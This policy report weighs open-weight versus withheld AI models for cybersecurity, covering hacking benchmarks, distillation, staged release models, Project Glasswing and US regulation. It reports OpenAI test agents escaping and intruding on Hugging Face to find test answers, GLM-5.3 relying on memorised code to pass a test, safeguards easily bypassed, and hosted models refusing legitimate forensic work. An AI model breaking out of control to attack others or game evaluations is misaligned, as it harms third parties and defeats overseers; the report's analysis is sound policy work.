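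| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight hacking model yet, but it was still far behind the leading closed models. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access.

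Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so a customer could get everything the table shows for that model. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table overstates what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

The evaluation was preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Eleven days is little time for outsiders to examine a model whose release nobody can reverse, and the institutes had only a week of that time before they reported.

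### Downloading a model and running it

Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights. There are 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, so an attacker would need at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. Commey therefore counts an actor's access to a release like Kimi K3 from the day the actor can also run it. For a state, that may be the day of publication. A lone attacker would have to rent the machines or pay a company that hosts the model.

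This obstacle is real but temporary. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year of their release. Skilled users can already do harm with smaller models. Researchers at Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of Z.AI's next model, public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

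### Has an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of what withholding achieves, because Anthropic deliberately restricted it. In April 2026, the company announced the model and described it as the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software while attackers had nothing comparable.

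Uren (2026) argued as early as June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap. Measurements at the time did not support this. GLM-5.2, that month's best open-weight model, matched Opus 4.6 at most. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Epoch AI still judged that no open-weight model could hack as well as Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

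The case for his view became much stronger on 14 August, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 harder tasks from Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target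 program in 4% of cases, which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Working with human researchers, it also found several unknown flaws in a browser component and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious web page.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in alarm about a Chinese open-weight competitor, but the finding also means that its own most guarded model was no longer unique, which is awkward for it to publish. Government evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put its lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counting back four months from the end of August gives the end of April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute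 found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Epoch AI's estimate suggests a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months before its release, in January or February 2026, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. The estimate comes from an index of how well models develop exploits to break into realistic systems, whereas the near-tie with Mythos Preview comes from a single benchmark that covers one component of one browser.

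The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks in which each stage depends on the one before. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Such a test can overstate how well a model would find flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, however, so it may not change the comparison between open and closed models.

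On this evidence, GLM-5.3 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits for a browser, but not at hacking as a whole. For that skill, Anthropic's restriction kept a comparable tool out of general circulation for four to five months. The leading closed models have improved since then.

An open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the best closed model. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches their users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attack required only one click from the user. Anyone whose software updates arrive late is exposed to such attacks, whether or not a better closed model exists.

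### How distillation shortens the lag

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and tasks, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the tasks involve programming or tool use, the answers can include the intermediate steps. This saves much of the computing power the developer would otherwise use to find good answers by trial and error. But the developer can't start until it can use the closed model, which is one reason a pure imitator stays behind.

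In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can help Chinese developers get close to the leading American developers but not catch up. The measured lags fit this claim, but they would look the same if Chinese developers had become good at training models themselves.

The evidence about particular models is also disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the joint evaluation supports him. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at building exploits. One would expect this of a model trained on Claude's answers, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and the copied material would therefore lack answers to them.

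That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had copied no one and paid little attention to hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but it is hard to explain as a copy because only selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview, so outsiders had few answers to copy. Z.AI may have learned from other closed models or developed the skill itself.

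If The Decoder is right about Kimi K3, filters that stop individual attackers also slow the spread of dangerous skills to the open-weight models that competitors train on a provider's answers. To get this benefit, the provider has to filter every account, even those it believes are harmless, because a competitor collecting answers for training will pose as an ordinary customer.

### How chip controls lengthen it

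The United States restricts the export of its most advanced AI chips to China. Training a stronger model generally takes more computing power, so a developer with fewer chips must either train a weaker model or take longer. Amodei wants stricter controls mainly to hold back the Chinese state, but he also expects them to delay open-weight models that criminals could misuse and that are outside US jurisdiction.

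CAISI has tracked the hacking ability of Chinese and American models since early 2025. Both have improved, and the Chinese models have stayed behind throughout. That would be expected if chip controls work, but American companies may lead for other reasons, such as money and experience, and nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have fared without the controls. According to AISI's figures, the lag in hacking ability shrank from 2025 to 2026 even though the controls were in force.

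How to interpret that depends partly on whether the controls kept the chips out. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, Kimi K3 is evidence of poor enforcement, and stopping the smuggling could lengthen the lag. If he is wrong, a Chinese company came close to the leading American companies in general ability without those chips, and stricter enforcement would probably achieve less than Amodei hopes.

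Chip controls also limit how many copies of a finished model a state can run, which matters for a model as large as Kimi K3. They do little against a criminal who rents computing power elsewhere. And because distillation lets a developer do more with each chip, chip controls will achieve less if Chinese companies can keep copying American models. Neither measure delays anyone if an American company publishes the weights of a leading model.

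## Do public weights help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. The signatories of the open letter of July 2026, including Nvidia, expect defenders to benefit more, because open weights let many teams detect and simulate attacks, and find and repair flaws. In his reply for Anthropic, Dario Amodei considers it "at least as likely" that broad access favours attackers, and his main example is biology.

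### Why biology may differ from software

Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defending people against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were ready within a year of the outbreak, but producing and distributing them took much longer.

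In software, a defender can use a model to look for the same flaws an attacker would, and each repair protects every machine that installs it. In biology, defenders who learn how someone might alter a virus still have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and distribute it. A better model speeds up only part of that work.

Attackers in biology face slow physical work too. They have to obtain materials and grow a virus, and no language model does this for them. Amodei gives no measurement of how much a model would shorten that work, and he wants tests before release to settle the question. Such tests can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but a government needs separate evidence on how long a vaccination campaign takes, which depends on factories and regulators, before it can tell which side gains.

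### Older theories of publication

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in 2020 whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. As Commey summarises their answer, it depends partly on whether secrecy would really keep attackers from learning the method and whether defenders can turn the published work into protection. Publication looks best when attackers already know a method and defenders can act on it. Amodei fears the opposite case in biology, in which attackers lack the method and no fix exists.

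Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe examined in 2019 how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. Giving both sides the same model resembles an equal investment, and it may still shift the balance. Commey gives the example of cheap drones in Ukraine, which first helped the weaker army observe and strike a larger opponent. Once both armies had drones, that advantage eroded, and cheap attacks forced defenders to use expensive countermeasures. The comparison is loose because drones need factories and trained operators, while anyone can copy model weights.

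Software security offers a closer precedent. Someone who discovers a flaw usually tells the vendor before the public, so that the vendor has time to write a patch. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out in 2008 how long that delay should be. A developer who shows a model to defenders before publishing it also gives them time to prepare, but attackers may find a substitute model in the meantime.

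### Commey's model of who is delayed

Commey's preprint expresses these considerations as formulas. While a developer withholds a model, both sophisticated adversaries and distributed defenders (the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software and networks) look for a substitute. Each group has a constant chance of success at any moment, so its average wait in years is one divided by its yearly rate of success. With illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries (λS) and 0.70 for defenders (λD), adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

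The next step is to add up how much use each group gets from the capability. Early access counts for more than late access, so Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group that had the model from the start would score 1/ρ, or about 2.86. A group that finds a substitute at time T scores e^(−ρT)/ρ, and averaging over all possible waits gives:

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This ratio is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, for adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, for defenders. Withholding therefore gives adversaries more use of the capability than it gives defenders, and always does if adversaries find substitutes faster.

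Commey then asks how much a release would add by a particular date. By time t a group has already found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), in which case the release gives it nothing new. The expected gain is therefore:

q · e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. With q set to 1 for both groups, releasing the weights adds about 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders after one year. Defenders gain more because they were more likely to lack a substitute.

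This is the best formal support for the letter's claim, but small changes to its inputs can reverse the result. Commey's baseline assumes the model is somewhat more useful for attack (1.10) than for defence (0.95), which narrows the gap in gains to about 0.43 for attackers against 0.47 for defenders. At these rates, attackers gain more from release once the model is about 28% more useful to them than to defenders. In biology, the difference could easily be larger.

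The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. A country could come close to this if its providers guarded their weights well and gave most legitimate defenders prompt access. The security case for publishing weights is therefore stronger where closed providers serve defenders badly.

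### Opportunistic attackers

Opportunistic attackers cannot steal or train a model, so Commey suggests that their rate of finding substitutes, λ, may be close to zero. If so, e^(−λt) is close to 1, and release gives them nearly the full value of the model. With q at 1, they gain about 1.00 after a year, twice as much as defenders.

That can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in a state's. Defenders then have a net advantage of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Opportunistic attackers cancel that advantage if a unit of capability does just 11% as much harm in their hands as in a state's. This calculation leaves out the further disadvantage that nobody can undo a release.

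The assumption that opportunistic attackers have no substitute holds only until someone else publishes one. In 2026 open-weight models generally followed closed ones by four to seven months. If these attackers wait six months on average for a foreign release, their rate of gaining access is 2 per year, and an earlier domestic release adds only about 0.14 to their probability of having access by the end of the year. But a foreign release reaches defenders, hostile states and criminals on the same day. Commey treats the groups' waits as independent and acknowledges that the model leaves out events that affect them all at once. Where foreign developers keep publishing, withholding weights mostly affects the few months before they catch up.

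A state may also already have a substitute for a model. Withholding the weights then takes nothing from that state, though it may still deprive defenders. In that case, the only security reasons left for withholding them are to prevent misuse by others and to avoid lasting losses.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can let selected defenders use a model first and publish the weights later. This defender-first window gives them an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts for a time τ, Commey gives the probability of success as:

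μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the expression in brackets accounts for the end of the window. In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average. With a one-year window, their probability of finishing first is about 0.70. Keeping the model private forever would raise that only to 0.72.

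If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, the rates are 0.5 and 4 per year, and the probability for a one-year window falls to about 0.11. An unlimited window would barely change that probability. A long period of restricted access can therefore achieve very little if the defenders who get the model are slow to act.

The formula also shows why biology is a hard case for staged release. If a countermeasure takes three years on average and adversaries keep their baseline rate, a one-year window succeeds about 19% of the time and an unlimited one 26%. Giving vaccine researchers a short head start would rarely be enough. A government would also have to slow adversaries' search for substitutes, or developers would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the published model.

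Commey's formula describes one representative deployment. It leaves out patches that do not work and the risk that a selected defender leaks the model, both of which would make the window less valuable.

### How the four policies rank

Commey compares four policies in a fuller simulation that also counts opportunistic misuse, the benefits of access and irreversible losses. Under controlled access, the provider keeps the weights. The defender-first window ends in a public release with safeguards. Under the other two policies, the provider publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, although sophisticated users can remove them.

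Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the inputs by varying thirteen of them together in 2,048 combinations and counting how often each policy came first. The wins under wide ranges come from a second set of combinations, in which the same inputs could vary more.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Wins, standard ranges | Wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | about 24% |
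| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

At the baseline, the best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the window at two years and warns against reading that 1.72-year length as a recommendation. This window does only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to include and are not probabilities that a policy is right. If the ranges are narrow, controlled access wins just 7.7% of the time.

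Controlled access is the best option in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter. Its share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries find substitutes faster. The share for safeguarded open weights rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the security work of many independent defenders becomes more productive.

The scores also include benefits only partly about security, such as privacy, competition and local control. At the baseline, open weights bring at least four times as much of this benefit as controlled access. In the lowest quarter of Commey's range for this advantage, controlled access wins 31.5% of the combinations, compared with 6.5% in the highest quarter. Open release keeps at least 40% of its baseline advantage even in the lowest quarter, so a government that cared only about preventing attacks would find controlled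 access more attractive than the headline figures suggest.

All of this comes from one author's preprint, and the inputs are illustrative assumptions. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders need to find an adequate substitute, how much harm newly enabled attackers would do, or how often providers block legitimate security work. The model can show what an argument about openness depends on, but not which policy is best for a government. Recent cases give some evidence on the unmeasured quantities.

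### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case of an open-weight model helping a defender. OpenAI had been testing models with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks, and some of them got onto the internet. According to OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, using methods that included stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. The company's later investigation identified an unreleased research model, whose weights were not public, as the main driver of the attack.

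Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the victim's technical account, in which the agent first took over a test environment hosted by an outside company and used it as a base to attack the system that processes datasets on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on a Hugging Face machine, and the agent then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with public models.

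The attacker had left a log of more than 17,000 actions. To find out what it had done, the security team had to show an AI model real attack commands and malicious code. Anthropic's hosted models, Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work" because of their guardrails (Fortune, 2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. Running the model locally also meant that none of the stolen credentials mentioned in the log left the company during the analysis.

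GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's team reconstruct the intrusion, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys, but it did not prevent the intrusion. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, eventually flagged the attack. But nobody raised the priority of the alerts while the attack was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

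Hugging Face then deployed mostly conventional protection. Staff closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. They tightened the rules on what may run on the company's clusters and changed the alert system so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

This is good evidence that a defender should have a capable model it can run itself, which Hugging Face also recommends. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 did the job despite trailing the best closed models by months in hacking. The hosted models fell short because they were not allowed to look at the material. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

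Commey notes that nobody has measured how often providers refuse such requests or compared hosted and self-hosted models on the same incident. A small hospital or water company may also lack the staff and hardware that let Hugging Face switch models during an emergency.

### Trusted access to hosted models

Providers can reduce such refusals by vetting defenders in advance. Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program by May 2026, two months before the intrusion. It lets security professionals use the company's models for legitimate work without some of the usual safeguards. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention the programme, so it is unclear whether membership would have let the requests through.

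Commey suggests an emergency mode for providers. An identified responder would get permission for one incident and work in an isolated space, where the provider would keep logs that nobody can alter and review them afterwards. The provider would also have to test whether an intruder could get in with stolen credentials, because an attacker who has just broken into a company may hold the login that gives its security team special access.

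Trusted access also leaves confidential evidence on someone else's computers. Commey instead proposes that an operator run a vetted model behind its own defences. A provider could in principle license a closed model for this purpose, which would solve the confidentiality problem without making the weights public. However, each extra copy would give thieves another chance to steal the weights.

### Project Glasswing

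Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, is the largest test so far of giving defenders a head start. The partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Simon Willison, an independent developer, found the restriction reasonable and described its purpose as giving the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

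The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs to open-source software were much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

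Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain in detail. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. His denial is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which the model showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability on record, although those tests measured carrying out attacks more than finding flaws.

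Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some had probably made repairs without announcing them, and there were too few people to do the work. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a flood of poor AI-generated reports had already overloaded them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

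The letter argues that open weights let many teams find and repair flaws. After Mythos Preview made flaws easy to find, the bottleneck became checking and repairing them. Publishing its weights would have brought maintainers still more reports, but it would also have let them search their own code and draft their own patches, as many Glasswing partners did.

There is some evidence that repairs go faster when the owners of the code have the tool themselves. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, business customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to these companies fixing their own software. It did not report how serious the flaws were, so the number is not directly comparable with the 75. Because Opus 4.7 is a closed model, the result still shows that a provider can distribute a useful defensive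 tool widely without publishing weights.

Glasswing's weakest point was its coverage. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The partners' work still protects others, because their software runs almost everywhere. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic also dropped an early confidentiality rule and let partners publish what they found.

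The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. In June it thought many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 had probably caught up at building browser exploits by the end of August.

Commey's formula gives a rough idea of what those months were worth. Suppose adversaries wait five months on average for a substitute and the window has no time limit. Defenders then win the race about 92% of the time if protection takes two weeks, but only about 45% of the time if it takes six months. Two weeks is Anthropic's figure for writing a patch, while six months is an assumed time for a patch to reach the people who need it.

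Glasswing did produce protection, including the repaired version of Firefox and a fix for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker imitate a bank's website. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws were repaired, so it is unclear how much more protection the project produced.

### Gold Eagle

The American government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to deal with the large number of vulnerabilities that AI finds. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it with private companies.

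AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure voluntarily submit vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle, which checks them, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It then passes them to software makers through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate scanning so that several organisations don't scan the same code. This could save overworked maintainers from reading repeated reports of the same flaw.

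The White House promised that Gold Eagle would bring patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". At launch, it reported only that the scheme had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, and gave no figures for patches or prevented attacks. Two weeks later, the government had still not explained how companies could join, how it would keep their information confidential or how it would set priorities, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the promises were overblown but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

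This evidence does not yet show that Gold Eagle protects anyone. If it works, it would make either option safer. It would raise the rate at which selected defenders finish under a defender-first window, and it would help the many teams that find flaws after an open release get them repaired.

### A free attack tool

There is less evidence about opportunistic attackers, who matter most in Commey's model. Malicious users quickly took up ARTEX, a publicly downloadable program that uses a language model to automate the stages of an intrusion. This is only indirect evidence about weights, because ARTEX is not itself a model and reports of its misuse do not specify which models attackers connected to it.

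A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX in late July 2026 for authorised security tests. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI warning described in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. The FBI said that ARTEX could let people with limited technical skill attack many organisations at once, and that some attackers had gained privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

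The developer stopped publishing the code in October, after the security company CrowdStrike reported attacks. Archived copies, translations and renamed versions continued to circulate, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. A developer who withdrew an open-weight model would face the same problem.

States may find free tools useful too. In December American officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies with the help of ARTEX, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If they are right, a group that could probably have built its own tool still found a public one worth using. Under Commey's model, such a group would gain nothing from release, so the model may understate how much publication helps sophisticated adversaries who want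 to save time or work at a larger scale.

Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that ARTEX floods its targets with attempts to exploit known flaws that they have not yet patched. To stop these attacks, an organisation needs to install updates that already exist, and it does not need a model as good as the attacker's. Many organisations are slow to install updates, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

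## What would strict regulation of a provider require, and would it hold?

Companies built the controls on today's hosted models, from biology filters to early access for defenders, mostly by choice. Strict regulation would make these controls a legal requirement. As of December 2026, no American company is regulated this way. The federal government has asked companies to commit to many of these duties voluntarily, and a few states have made some of them binding. The federal government has also forced a provider to withdraw its best models on one occasion, which is the most useful evidence so far on how compulsion would work.

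### The American position in December 2026

The main federal document is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, security agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

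Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. He postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and several technology executives, as Mitchell wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

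On 4 August officials met the leading companies to discuss the framework that carries out the order. The framework covers American developers' top closed models and exempts open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Open-weight models did not match the best American products at the time, but the exemption also covered GLM-5.3, the strong hacking model that Z.AI announced ten days later.

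On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, so that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
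2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

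Some state laws are stricter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also has a law on frontier models. These laws may not last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

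Congress could replace the promises with legal duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. That is short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so a binding law would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

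### Licences and tests before release

A register lets the government know who is developing dangerous models. A licence also lets it set conditions and withdraw permission. Both mainly help prevent attacks by non-state actors, since an agency can't inspect a provider it doesn't know about. New York's register is the closest American rule. There is no federal register, and no American law makes permission to sell a frontier model depend on how well the provider protects the model.

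Testing models before release serves the same goal and also gives defenders time to prepare for new abilities. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties in this area, but the closest U.S. federal equivalent, set out in the June order, is voluntary. A developer can decline to take part, or can take part and still release a model that worried the testers.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with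 chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

If the government misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from an agency that delays indefinitely, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations cannot make up for a shortage of government evaluators, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The government would therefore have to hire enough evaluators to identify and refuse dangerous models before the deadline.

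The NSA could accept some doubt when approving a closed model, because the provider can still tighten the safeguards after release.

### Protecting the weights

Protecting the weights matters most for keeping rival states from gaining an advantage, because intelligence services are the most likely to steal them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale of five security levels (SL), each describing a system that can probably withstand a given class of attacker.

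| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
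| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND researchers identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing or coercing staff. Many of their recommendations are simple in principle. A developer should keep few copies of the weights, give few people access to them, and require programs to use them only through a narrow, well-tested interface. The highest security level is much harder to reach, and RAND expected it to take years of further investment.

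When Anthropic introduced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve sensitive access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The speed limit works because the files are so large. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 16 days to copy a model as big as Kimi K3, and someone might notice in that time.

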